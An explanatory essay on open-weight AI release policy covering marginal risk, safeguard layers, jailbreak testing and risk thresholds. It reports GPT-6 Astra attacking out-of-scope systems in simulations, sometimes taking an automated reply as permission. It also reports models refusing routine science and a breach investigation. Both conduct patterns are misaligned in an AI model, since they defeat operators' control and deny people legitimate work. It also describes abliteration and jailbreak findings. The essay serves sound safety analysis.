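American politicians have worried more about who makes open models. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of their seven-month investigation. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to strengthen American alternatives.

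Uren approves of the plan to support American open models but finds the account of the security risks vague. One of the companies investigated, DoorDash, already treats everything its models produce as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. A ban on official use would protect government systems from a model with hidden faults, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model to attack them. An American open model with the same abilities would be equally useful to that criminal.

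The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, published in November, rejects the idea that open models are inherently more dangerous. It argues that restrictions favouring closed models are the greater risk, because they would harm innovation and give governments more power over access to information. This is a fair warning about broad laws, since most open models are far from the frontier. It is less persuasive about the few open models near the frontier, because the paper mentions flexibility, cost and liberty but doesn't address the fact that published weights can't be recalled.

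The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American developers the antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats, if they publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. Anthropic also wants governments to test sufficiently capable models independently, including successors to GLM-5.3. The Manhattan Institute admits that few models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. GLM-5.3 has probably reduced that number further, because American models now have to compete with one that can already write exploits.

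## Marginal risk as a test for release

Since Z.ai published GLM-5.3, any company with an equally good hacking model can argue that publishing it would do little harm, because attackers already have one. This is a claim about marginal risk, the difference that a release makes:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Marginal risk differs from total risk, which is the expected harm from every source, and from residual risk, which is the risk a model still poses once all its safeguards are in place. Suppose hackers would do $500 million of damage to hospitals next year without a certain model and $520 million with it. Of that $520 million, $80 million would come from attacks that used the model despite its safeguards, but the hackers could have done $60 million of that damage with other tools. The total risk is $520 million, the model's residual risk is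 $80 million, and its marginal risk is $20 million.

Marginal risk can also be negative. If hospitals used the same model to repair flaws that would have cost them another $30 million, its release would reduce the total damage by $10 million, even though criminals were misusing it. When the marginal risk is small, withholding this one model would do little to protect the hospitals, but they may still be in danger.

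### Six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a procedure for assessing the marginal risk of open models, one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
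4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to two examples. The first was the automated search for flaws in software. Attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools first. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, so they judged the marginal risk low. The second was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, but open image models could be fine-tuned on a particular person, required little skill and often ran on a phone. These models had already harmed victims, so the marginal risk was considerable.

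The verdict on software flaws is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, makes both assumptions doubtful. Because they stated their assumptions, readers can see why the verdict needs revising.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded only that those six did not show an added risk by themselves, not that they were wrong. Missing evidence also doesn't show that the added risk is small. The framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the risk with the benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

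### The choice of baseline

A company can make the same model look dangerous or harmless by choosing what to compare it with. The table uses invented numbers for a hypothetical model that gives a novice a 6% chance of completing some dangerous laboratory procedure.

| Baseline | Chance of success without the release | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only books and web search | 2% | 4 points, or three times the chance |
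| Closed models, whose safeguards sometimes fail | 4% | 2 points, or half as much again |
| Existing open models | 5% | 1 point, or a fifth more |

For a single release decision, the right baseline is what people could use if the company withheld the model. Here that is an existing open model. Comparing the model with having no AI at all is still useful, but it measures how much risk AI as a whole has added, which one company can't undo.

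It is harder to decide whether the baseline for marginal risk should include closed models. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since its safeguards can fail too. But if a company publishes weights because a closed model can already be tricked into giving the same help, the risk from those weights will remain even if the closed model's developer later fixes its safeguards.

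Zhang adds that marginal risk assessments can mislead because companies need a shared baseline to compare results, which is often hard to establish. Two companies using different baselines could test equally dangerous models and honestly report very different marginal risks.

### gpt-oss

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked two questions before it published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the company's High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. The second, the only one about marginal risk, was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

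In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI played the part of an attacker who has an open-weight model, technical expertise and over a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

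For biology, the team compared gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. But on most tests, another open model matched or nearly matched the version OpenAI planned to release when that version was used without a browser.

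For hacking, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3, and gpt-oss never did better. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. These results show that gpt-oss was weak at hacking in absolute terms, but not whether it was better or worse than other open models.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High, and the company published gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological ability. They fine-tuned only their own model, so the comparison probably exaggerated its lead over other open models, making the estimate of marginal risk cautious. Their estimate of the model's absolute ability is less cautious because the training sets were small, the agents had simple tools, and they did not try to restore the biological text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.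 Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the real tasks.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab relied more heavily on marginal risk when it published Inkling, its first model, on 15 July 2026. Neither Inkling nor its smaller version was among the most capable models, so the lab mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It did not rule out added risk just because a model had no new dangerous abilities, since a model can also add risk by making existing abilities easier to use, for instance by accepting images and speech or being simple to customise.

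The company's own tests covered:

- knowledge of weapons and hacking, and the ability to apply it in realistic settings;
- direct requests for harmful content, and misuse of the model as an agent;
- harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages, paired with harmless requests that looked similar.

It also fine-tuned the models to bring out their most dangerous abilities and, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), tested versions with refusals suppressed.

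Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models.

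This is plausible, because Inkling scored below Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on every reasoning and agent test for which the model card gives both results, including 63.8% against 82.7% on command-line tasks. But the card doesn't give the scores from the dangerous-capability tests, so readers can't see how close the two models were on them. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 only a month before, and if it had waited, the same tests of Inkling might have shown a larger marginal risk.

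Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines also used data generated by several existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. An open release can therefore make later models easier to build while lowering their measured marginal risk.

### Trials with people

Both companies relied mainly on tests of what a model can do by itself. An uplift trial measures what a model adds to people's abilities. Researchers divide volunteers into groups at random, give one group the model, and compare how many people in each group complete a task. With enough volunteers, differences in talent and experience between the groups should even out.

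*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

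The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures even when they did not finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

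AI may still have helped, despite this result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that they estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

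The trial also differed from a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. They had only eight weeks and could not study at home. Many made limited use of the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. A determined group with more time, money and skill might get much more help from the models, and newer models are more capable. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

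The trial also has the wrong baseline for a release decision. It compares AI with no AI, but a company that wants to publish a model needs to know what it would add to the open models people already have. Measuring that directly is hardly feasible. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 6% in the hypothetical example above. Companies therefore have to infer small differences between models from written tests, which may poorly predict what novices can do in a laboratory.

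### Small increases that add up

Even a perfectly measured marginal risk can mislead if each company considers only its own release. Suppose that ten companies publish models one after another, and each release raises the risk of some disaster by 5% over the level it found. The combined effect is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63.

The risk has risen by 63%, although every company can truthfully report that it added only 5%. Wallace and colleagues saw this danger in their own method and recommend considering absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases could gradually raise risk to a dangerous level without any single release increasing it sharply.

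Two companies with equally dangerous models can increase risk by releasing them at the same time. If each company releases its model because it expects the other to, each will treat the danger as already present, and neither will count it as marginal risk.

One remedy is to compare each model with what people could do at a fixed past date, rather than with the models already available. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does this for biology. A model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices to create a known biological threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI therefore tested gpt-oss against both baselines, using the fixed one in its first question and the models already available in its second.

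With a fixed baseline, small increases can't accumulate unnoticed. If the ten companies agreed to keep the risk no more than 20% above its original level, they could make three releases, which together would raise it by about 16%. A fourth would bring the total increase to nearly 22% and break the limit.

But this seems unfair to the fourth company, which added no more risk than the others did. The objection is stronger if its model is no better than the three already published, because withholding it would deprive people of its benefits without reducing the danger. A fixed baseline penalizes this company for risk that others created, and it may reward companies that hurry to publish before the limit is reached.

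The objection is a good reason not to use a fixed baseline as the only test for a single release, but it isn't a reason to stop measuring the total risk. If the total is already too high, governments and software makers need to know, even if the latest release didn't raise it. They can then strengthen defences or agree on limits for the next, more capable models. A company also shouldn't treat a release that raises the risk by 5% like one that adds nothing just because both are small steps.

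Old baselines also become harder to measure against. To recreate an internet without AI in 2025, Hong and colleagues had to block AI services, including the AI summaries in search engines, on both the participants' devices and the network. Defences change too, so an attack method that worked in 2021 may fail now.

Tse and colleagues weigh the benefits of openness against marginal risk, but they also want developers of open models to set more conservative triggers for testing than developers of closed ones. The same ability is more likely to lead to misuse when nobody can add controls later. This seems a sensible way to combine the two approaches, though it doesn't settle who would count the increases in risk across companies.

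### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some companies apply similar reasoning to their own safety rules. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to do four things first:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed;
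- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI still applied the existing levels to Astra in September.

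Anthropic's policy has long warned that the company might drop important commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) went further and dropped the pledge to pause. It also has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps. GovAI notes that Anthropic also promised a risk report every three to six months, assessing both the marginal risk from Anthropic and the overall risk. These reports should let readers tell when Anthropic is adding little to a situation that is already dangerous.

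As with security, one company's strict safeguards achieve less when a rival has none, but these clauses let the least careful company lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI's conditions limit this by requiring it to remain more protective and explain itself publicly. But its third condition is another marginal test, and several adjustments could each pass it while together raising the risk considerably. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it meets the conditions, while a competitor is putting it under commercial pressure.

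A clause of this kind is easier to defend when the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can then withdraw the help that model provides. If the rival only hosts the model, it may repair the safeguards within weeks. A company that relaxed its own rules in the meantime should then restore them, but OpenAI's published conditions don't require this.

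## Safeguards and guidance for users

A company that wants to relax its rules because a rival's safeguards are weaker has to know how well both companies' safeguards work. A safeguard is a technical or procedural measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful use or behaviour. User guidance is the rules, documents and warnings that tell people how they may and should use a model. A safeguard can stop someone who wants to get round it, while guidance helps only if people read it and are willing to follow it. For example, a rule against asking for working exploits is guidance, while software that blocks the answer and a procedure for closing the accounts of people who break the rule are both safeguards.

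### The layers

Companies that host their models usually combine several safeguards:

- Refusal training builds refusals into the model's weights.
- Filters check requests, answers or both, and can block an answer or stop it halfway.
- Account monitoring examines a user's activity over days or weeks, and can reveal a pattern that no single request shows.
- Identity checks tie an account to a real person or company, which makes it harder to return under another name after a ban.
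- Rate limits cap the number of requests a user can make in a given time.
- Withdrawal of access means closing an account, switching off a feature or taking the whole model offline.

The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to build a filter. A company can instruct an ordinary language model to judge each text, which is easy to set up but slow and expensive at scale. Training a smaller model for the purpose takes longer but costs less per request. The cheapest option is a probe, a simple classifier that examines the model's internal activity instead of its words. Probes barely delay the answer, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model.

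Users lose some privacy when a company monitors their conversations, because the company has to store them and its staff may read the ones that software flags. The stored conversations are also a target for theft. Gipiškis and colleagues note that measures meant to reduce risk can also create it, and monitoring seems a clear example.

One layer of safeguards can use information from another. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This makes the flags more useful, but an honest researcher who is flagged by mistake may also be refused more often.

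The table shows which layers remain once other people have the weights.

| Layer | API access | Gated download | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works, and the developer can improve it | Recipients can remove it | Anyone can remove it and share the result |
| Filters | Work | Only if the recipient runs them, which a contract can require | Only if the user or a host chooses to run them |
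| Account monitoring | Works | No, though a contract can require the recipient to keep records | No, though a host can monitor its own customers |
| Identity checks | Work, at sign-up and later | Work once, before the download | No |
| Rate limits | Work | No | No; only the user's hardware limits use |
| Withdrawal of access | Works for future use | By contract; copies remain | No |
| Hidden marks that identify AI-made content | Work, if the developer adds them | Recipients can leave them out | Users can leave them out |

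The last row comes from Tse and colleagues, who worry that unmarked text and images make large disinformation campaigns cheaper and harder to trace.

Removing refusals from open models is so common that it has a name, abliteration. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under "abliterated" on Hugging Face. Many of these are presumably versions of the same few models, but someone who wants a model without refusals can probably download one instead of making it.

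### When several layers fail together

Layers of safeguards can fail together, as can the claims in a safety case. For example, three layers might each miss 10% of harmful requests (an invented figure). If their failures are independent, 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three miss the same requests, 10% get through, as many as with one layer.

Even a small overlap does a lot of damage. Suppose that 1% of harmful requests are of a kind that no layer recognises, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. To miss 10% overall, each layer has to miss about 9.1% of the rest. The share that gets through is then

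0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 1.07%.

This is more than ten times the figure for independent failures, although each layer would get exactly the same score in a separate test.

Safeguard layers are likely to share some failures, because a company may build them from the same list of dangerous subjects or train them on the same examples. A subject missing from the list is then missing from every layer. The layers should share fewer failures if they use different evidence, such as the text of the request, the model's internal activity and the account's history.

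Attackers can also try again. If 0.1% of requests get through and the results are independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance is about 2%. Account monitoring and rate limits are therefore useful even when they can't detect a dangerous answer.

### Tests of hosted safeguards

Testing a model only with all its safeguards on can hide a failure in one of them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of one OpenAI model, which differed only in their safeguards. In one test, SecureBio asked the model, working as an agent, to help evade the checks that companies make before manufacturing DNA to order. With all its safeguards in place, the model refused every request. With the biology filters switched off, it refused only 2.1%, although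 earlier OpenAI models had refused them all under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request without the filters. OpenAI released the model to the public on 17 November, about three weeks after the testing began.

Nobody who tested only the finished product could have found this fault. It mattered because attackers sometimes get past filters and OpenAI turns off some filters for vetted customers.

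Anthropic has published fuller figures than most developers on the drawbacks of its filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects. They then tested a Claude model with 10,000 artificial attempts to get round its safeguards. The filters reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary requests that the system refused, and increased the computation required by 23.7%.

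Human testers are harder to withstand. An earlier version of the filters had withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused far too many harmless requests. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a more practical version in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a method that overcomes a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that screens every conversation with low-compute probes and sends only suspicious conversations to a stronger filter. This design refused 0.05% of real traffic.

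The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It has found one in every system it has tested, but reports that finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes an increase from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies leads the institute's red team, which attacks systems to test them. He attributes the gains to the effort companies put into safeguards, since more capable models were hardly more resistant than weaker ones.

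That effort is uneven. Davies's team needed about five hours to overcome one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team had obtained hacking advice from what was then the newest version of ChatGPT after about six hours.

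A safeguard that takes an expert six hours to break would stop most amateurs but not an intelligence agency. An expert who finds a jailbreak can also share it with people who could not have found it themselves. But developers often give testers more freedom than a real attacker would have, such as higher rate limits, so a company might close an attacker's account long before the six hours were up. The tests also lead to repairs. AISI found dozens of weaknesses during joint biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped to fix the critical ones.

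Outside testers depend on companies, and sometimes governments, for access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a report that the White House asked both companies in September not to share their latest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. AISI was also unable to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release that month.

Safeguards also have to catch harmful actions that no user requested. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which language models simulated an entire hacking exercise, so nothing Astra did could affect a real system. AISI switched off the filters against cyberattacks to see what Astra would attempt. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside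 the exercise in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to specify which systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked systems outside that scope. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. Instructions to a model, like guidance to people, are therefore not always followed. The public product has filters that should block such attacks, so the 29.2% isn't its failure rate. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation.

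### Requests refused by mistake

Mistaken refusals mostly affect people whose work resembles misuse, so even an overall refusal rate of 0.05% can mean frequent refusals for them. If biologists made 0.5% of all requests (an invented figure) and received all the refusals, they would have 10% of their requests refused.

SecureBio's BioTIER test includes high-risk and safe biology questions, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk questions and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk questions.

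Companies can sometimes stop more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the tradeoff "real but bounded". When Google added a layer of refusals to its API, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the hazardous questions and still answered as many harmless ones as before. OpenAI makes a similar claim for GPT-6 Astra, based on its own tests.

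LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, reports in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. Filters that react more to alarming words than to dangerous aims would produce this pattern. In a separate analysis, LatchBio found no mistaken refusals by xAI's Grok 4.6, while other models sometimes refused harmless tasks such as designing cancer vaccines.

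Hugging Face ran into mistaken refusals while investigating the July 2026 break-in. Its staff wanted a model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting the attackers' real commands and exploits. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work", according to Hugging Face's later report, quoted in Fortune (2026). Using GLM-5.2 on its own servers, the team did in hours what would usually take days.

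An attacker might submit the same commands to get a failed exploit repaired. A filter could partly separate the two cases by what the user asks for, since explaining what an attack did usually reveals less than improving it. But a good explanation can also help an attacker, and the filter would still make mistakes.

Knowing who is asking would help more. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already had programmes for vetted defenders, but a company in the middle of an attack has little time to apply. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own systems, which a hosted model could not have done even if it had never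 refused.

NVIDIA cited the incident when it launched an alliance to promote open AI tools for defenders, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. This seems right, because the incident shows a drawback of those safeguards but not how many attacks they prevent.

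### Training open models to resist tampering

Since anyone can fine-tune an open model, its developer would like safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning. Tamper-resistant training tries to produce them by rehearsing the attack. In the method of Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the developer does roughly the following:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful material, as an attacker would.
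2. Measure how much harmful ability the copy has after the attack.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. Train the original on ordinary material as well, so that it stays useful, and repeat the process with other simulated attacks.

The developer is trying to minimise

error on ordinary tasks + λ × average harmful ability after a simulated attack,

where λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for more resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, at some cost in ordinary ability.

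Such safeguards often fail against attacks the developer didn't simulate during training. The simulated attacks must be short because the developer has to run them repeatedly, while a real attacker can train the model for much longer and with other methods. Preventing harmful fine-tuning also conflicts with allowing useful fine-tuning. People choose open models partly because they can teach the models new skills, and fine-tuning works the same way on dangerous biology as on harmless biology.

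Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The protection sometimes failed when they repeated the original tests with small variations. They concluded that such tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

A safeguard can pass a developer's tests and still fail against a persistent attacker. Suppose, for illustration, each randomly chosen attack has a 3% chance of breaking the safeguard. A developer who tries 20 attacks will see no failures 54% of the time, and may announce that the safeguard works, but it has only a 0.2% chance of surviving 200 attacks. Unlike the developer of a hosted model, the developer of an open model could not notice somebody making 200 attempts.

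The choice of measure can also mislead. A model may fail multiple-choice questions on a subject but still write useful answers about it. It may also appear safe only because the training has damaged it, so that it answers every question badly. The cost of undoing a safeguard is more informative than the number of training steps it survives. Data filtering lasted for up to 10,000 steps, but Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of undoing it at less than $100.

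### What guidance does, and for whom

A usage policy lists the uses a developer forbids. It helps honest businesses decide what not to build and gives the developer grounds for closing a customer's account. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman found 127 different restrictions in the policies of 30 developers, who rarely disclosed how they enforced them. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which rules a company enforces.

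A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how a model should behave. Developers use these documents to produce or grade training examples, and users can check them to see whether a strange answer was a mistake or the company's policy. A published specification may still be unclear, and the model may not follow it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote requests that forced models to choose between two principles. They found more than 70,000 cases in which twelve leading models differed significantly, and traced some of the disagreement to contradictions and gaps in the specifications.

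A system card reports how the developer tested a model, what dangers it found and which safeguards it added. Its main readers are regulators, researchers and companies that build on the model. Barrett and colleagues recommend publishing most of this information but accept that developers may leave out details such as security weaknesses, especially if auditors can see the omitted details.

Readers also have to check which version of the model produced each result. The hacking results in OpenAI's account of Astra came from the version for vetted defenders, not the public one. SecureBio's scores for biological knowledge leave out the questions the model refused. Such figures help a regulator judge what a thief could do with the weights, but they overstate the help the public can get.

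Companies that build products on a model need more practical instructions, such as which uses the developer has tested, which filters to leave on and when a person should approve the model's actions. These instructions matter most for open models, because the company building the product has to supply every safeguard outside the weights. Developers can also provide tools, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that labels content according to whatever policy the product's builder writes. Builders still need to test such tools on their own products, since LatchBio concluded that the downloadable filters it examined do not stop new biological threats.

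The law may require warnings to users, but a warning that reduces people's trust in a model doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. Bo, Wan and Anderson, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), gave 400 people difficult questions and let them revise their answers after seeing a language model's advice. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer or another feature meant to prevent overreliance. These features made people less likely to accept bad advice, but generally did not make them better at deciding when to rely on the model. A blanket warning that the model can make mistakes gives users no way to tell which answers are wrong.

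### A licence condition on a model anyone can download

Licence terms apply even to copies on other people's computers. To enforce them, though, the developer has to discover the violation, identify who is responsible and find a court that can act.

Meta's terms for Llama forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of the models for military intelligence work (*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*). Meta said this use was unauthorised, but it could not switch off the copy, and a lawsuit against a Chinese military institute would have had little chance of success. A few days later Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The ban had mainly restrained users like these, who were likely to obey the licence and ask for an exception.

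Licences can be more effective against intermediaries. A cloud company or a model library can be identified and contacted, and has something to lose, so a developer can ask it to remove a version that breaks the terms. The people who made that version can still share it elsewhere, but fewer people will find it. Z.ai gave up even this option when it released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to distribute altered versions, including ones without refusals.

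## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

No set of safeguards removes every danger, so a company that releases a frontier model accepts some risk, whether or not it says how much. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Companies that had set thresholds had defined them by what a model can do.

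### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a stated amount of computing power used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have extra duties. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. As a hypothetical example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

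| Threshold | What it measures well | What it measures badly | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The size of a training run, which the company knows in advance | Particular skills, and how people will use the model | Picking out models that need a closer look |
| Capability | What the model can do in tests | How many people would misuse it, and how well others can defend themselves | Triggering stronger safeguards |
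| Risk | Harm itself, in units that make different dangers comparable | Rare disasters with no track record, because the estimates are unreliable | Setting capability thresholds, and checking decisions |

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 without any new pretraining, so both models would have fallen on the same side of a threshold based on pretraining compute. Capability tests would show the difference. But the same ability is more dangerous in a model anyone can download than in one a company gives to 50 vetted laboratories, and only a risk estimate accounts for that.

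OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It gives no figure for how likely such harm may be, which a complete risk threshold would need. Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments explicitly determine whether a risk is acceptable, but its framework is also organised around capability levels, and the company added a new kind of level in April 2026.

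Companies also use capability thresholds in different ways. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that some use them to decide when to stop work or withhold a model, while others attach a specific set of safeguards to each level. An announcement that a model has crossed a threshold may therefore mean different things at different companies.

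### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries put numbers on acceptable risk. In American aviation, according to Koessler and colleagues, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

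Many industries set two limits like this and require operators to make any risk between them "as low as reasonably practicable". Operators must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Critics say this rule is vague and can stifle innovation, but it does give companies a reason to keep improving after they have met the minimum.

The aviation and nuclear figures are easy to misread because they use different units. At the aviation limit, an airliner that flew 3,000 hours a year would have a three-in-a-million chance of such a failure each year, and a fleet of 10,000 would have about a 3% chance of at least one (the hours and fleet size are invented). A limit for AI could be misread in the same way. If people had a billion conversations a day with a model, a limit of one disaster per billion conversations would allow one a day on average, even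 though it sounds extremely strict.

Copying a limit from another industry doesn't resolve the question either, because those limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million per year, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion per year, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. Regulators can instead look at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, or compare costs and benefits. Maritime regulators compared costs and benefits. They used aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh one expected death, and measured that benefit by company revenue. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

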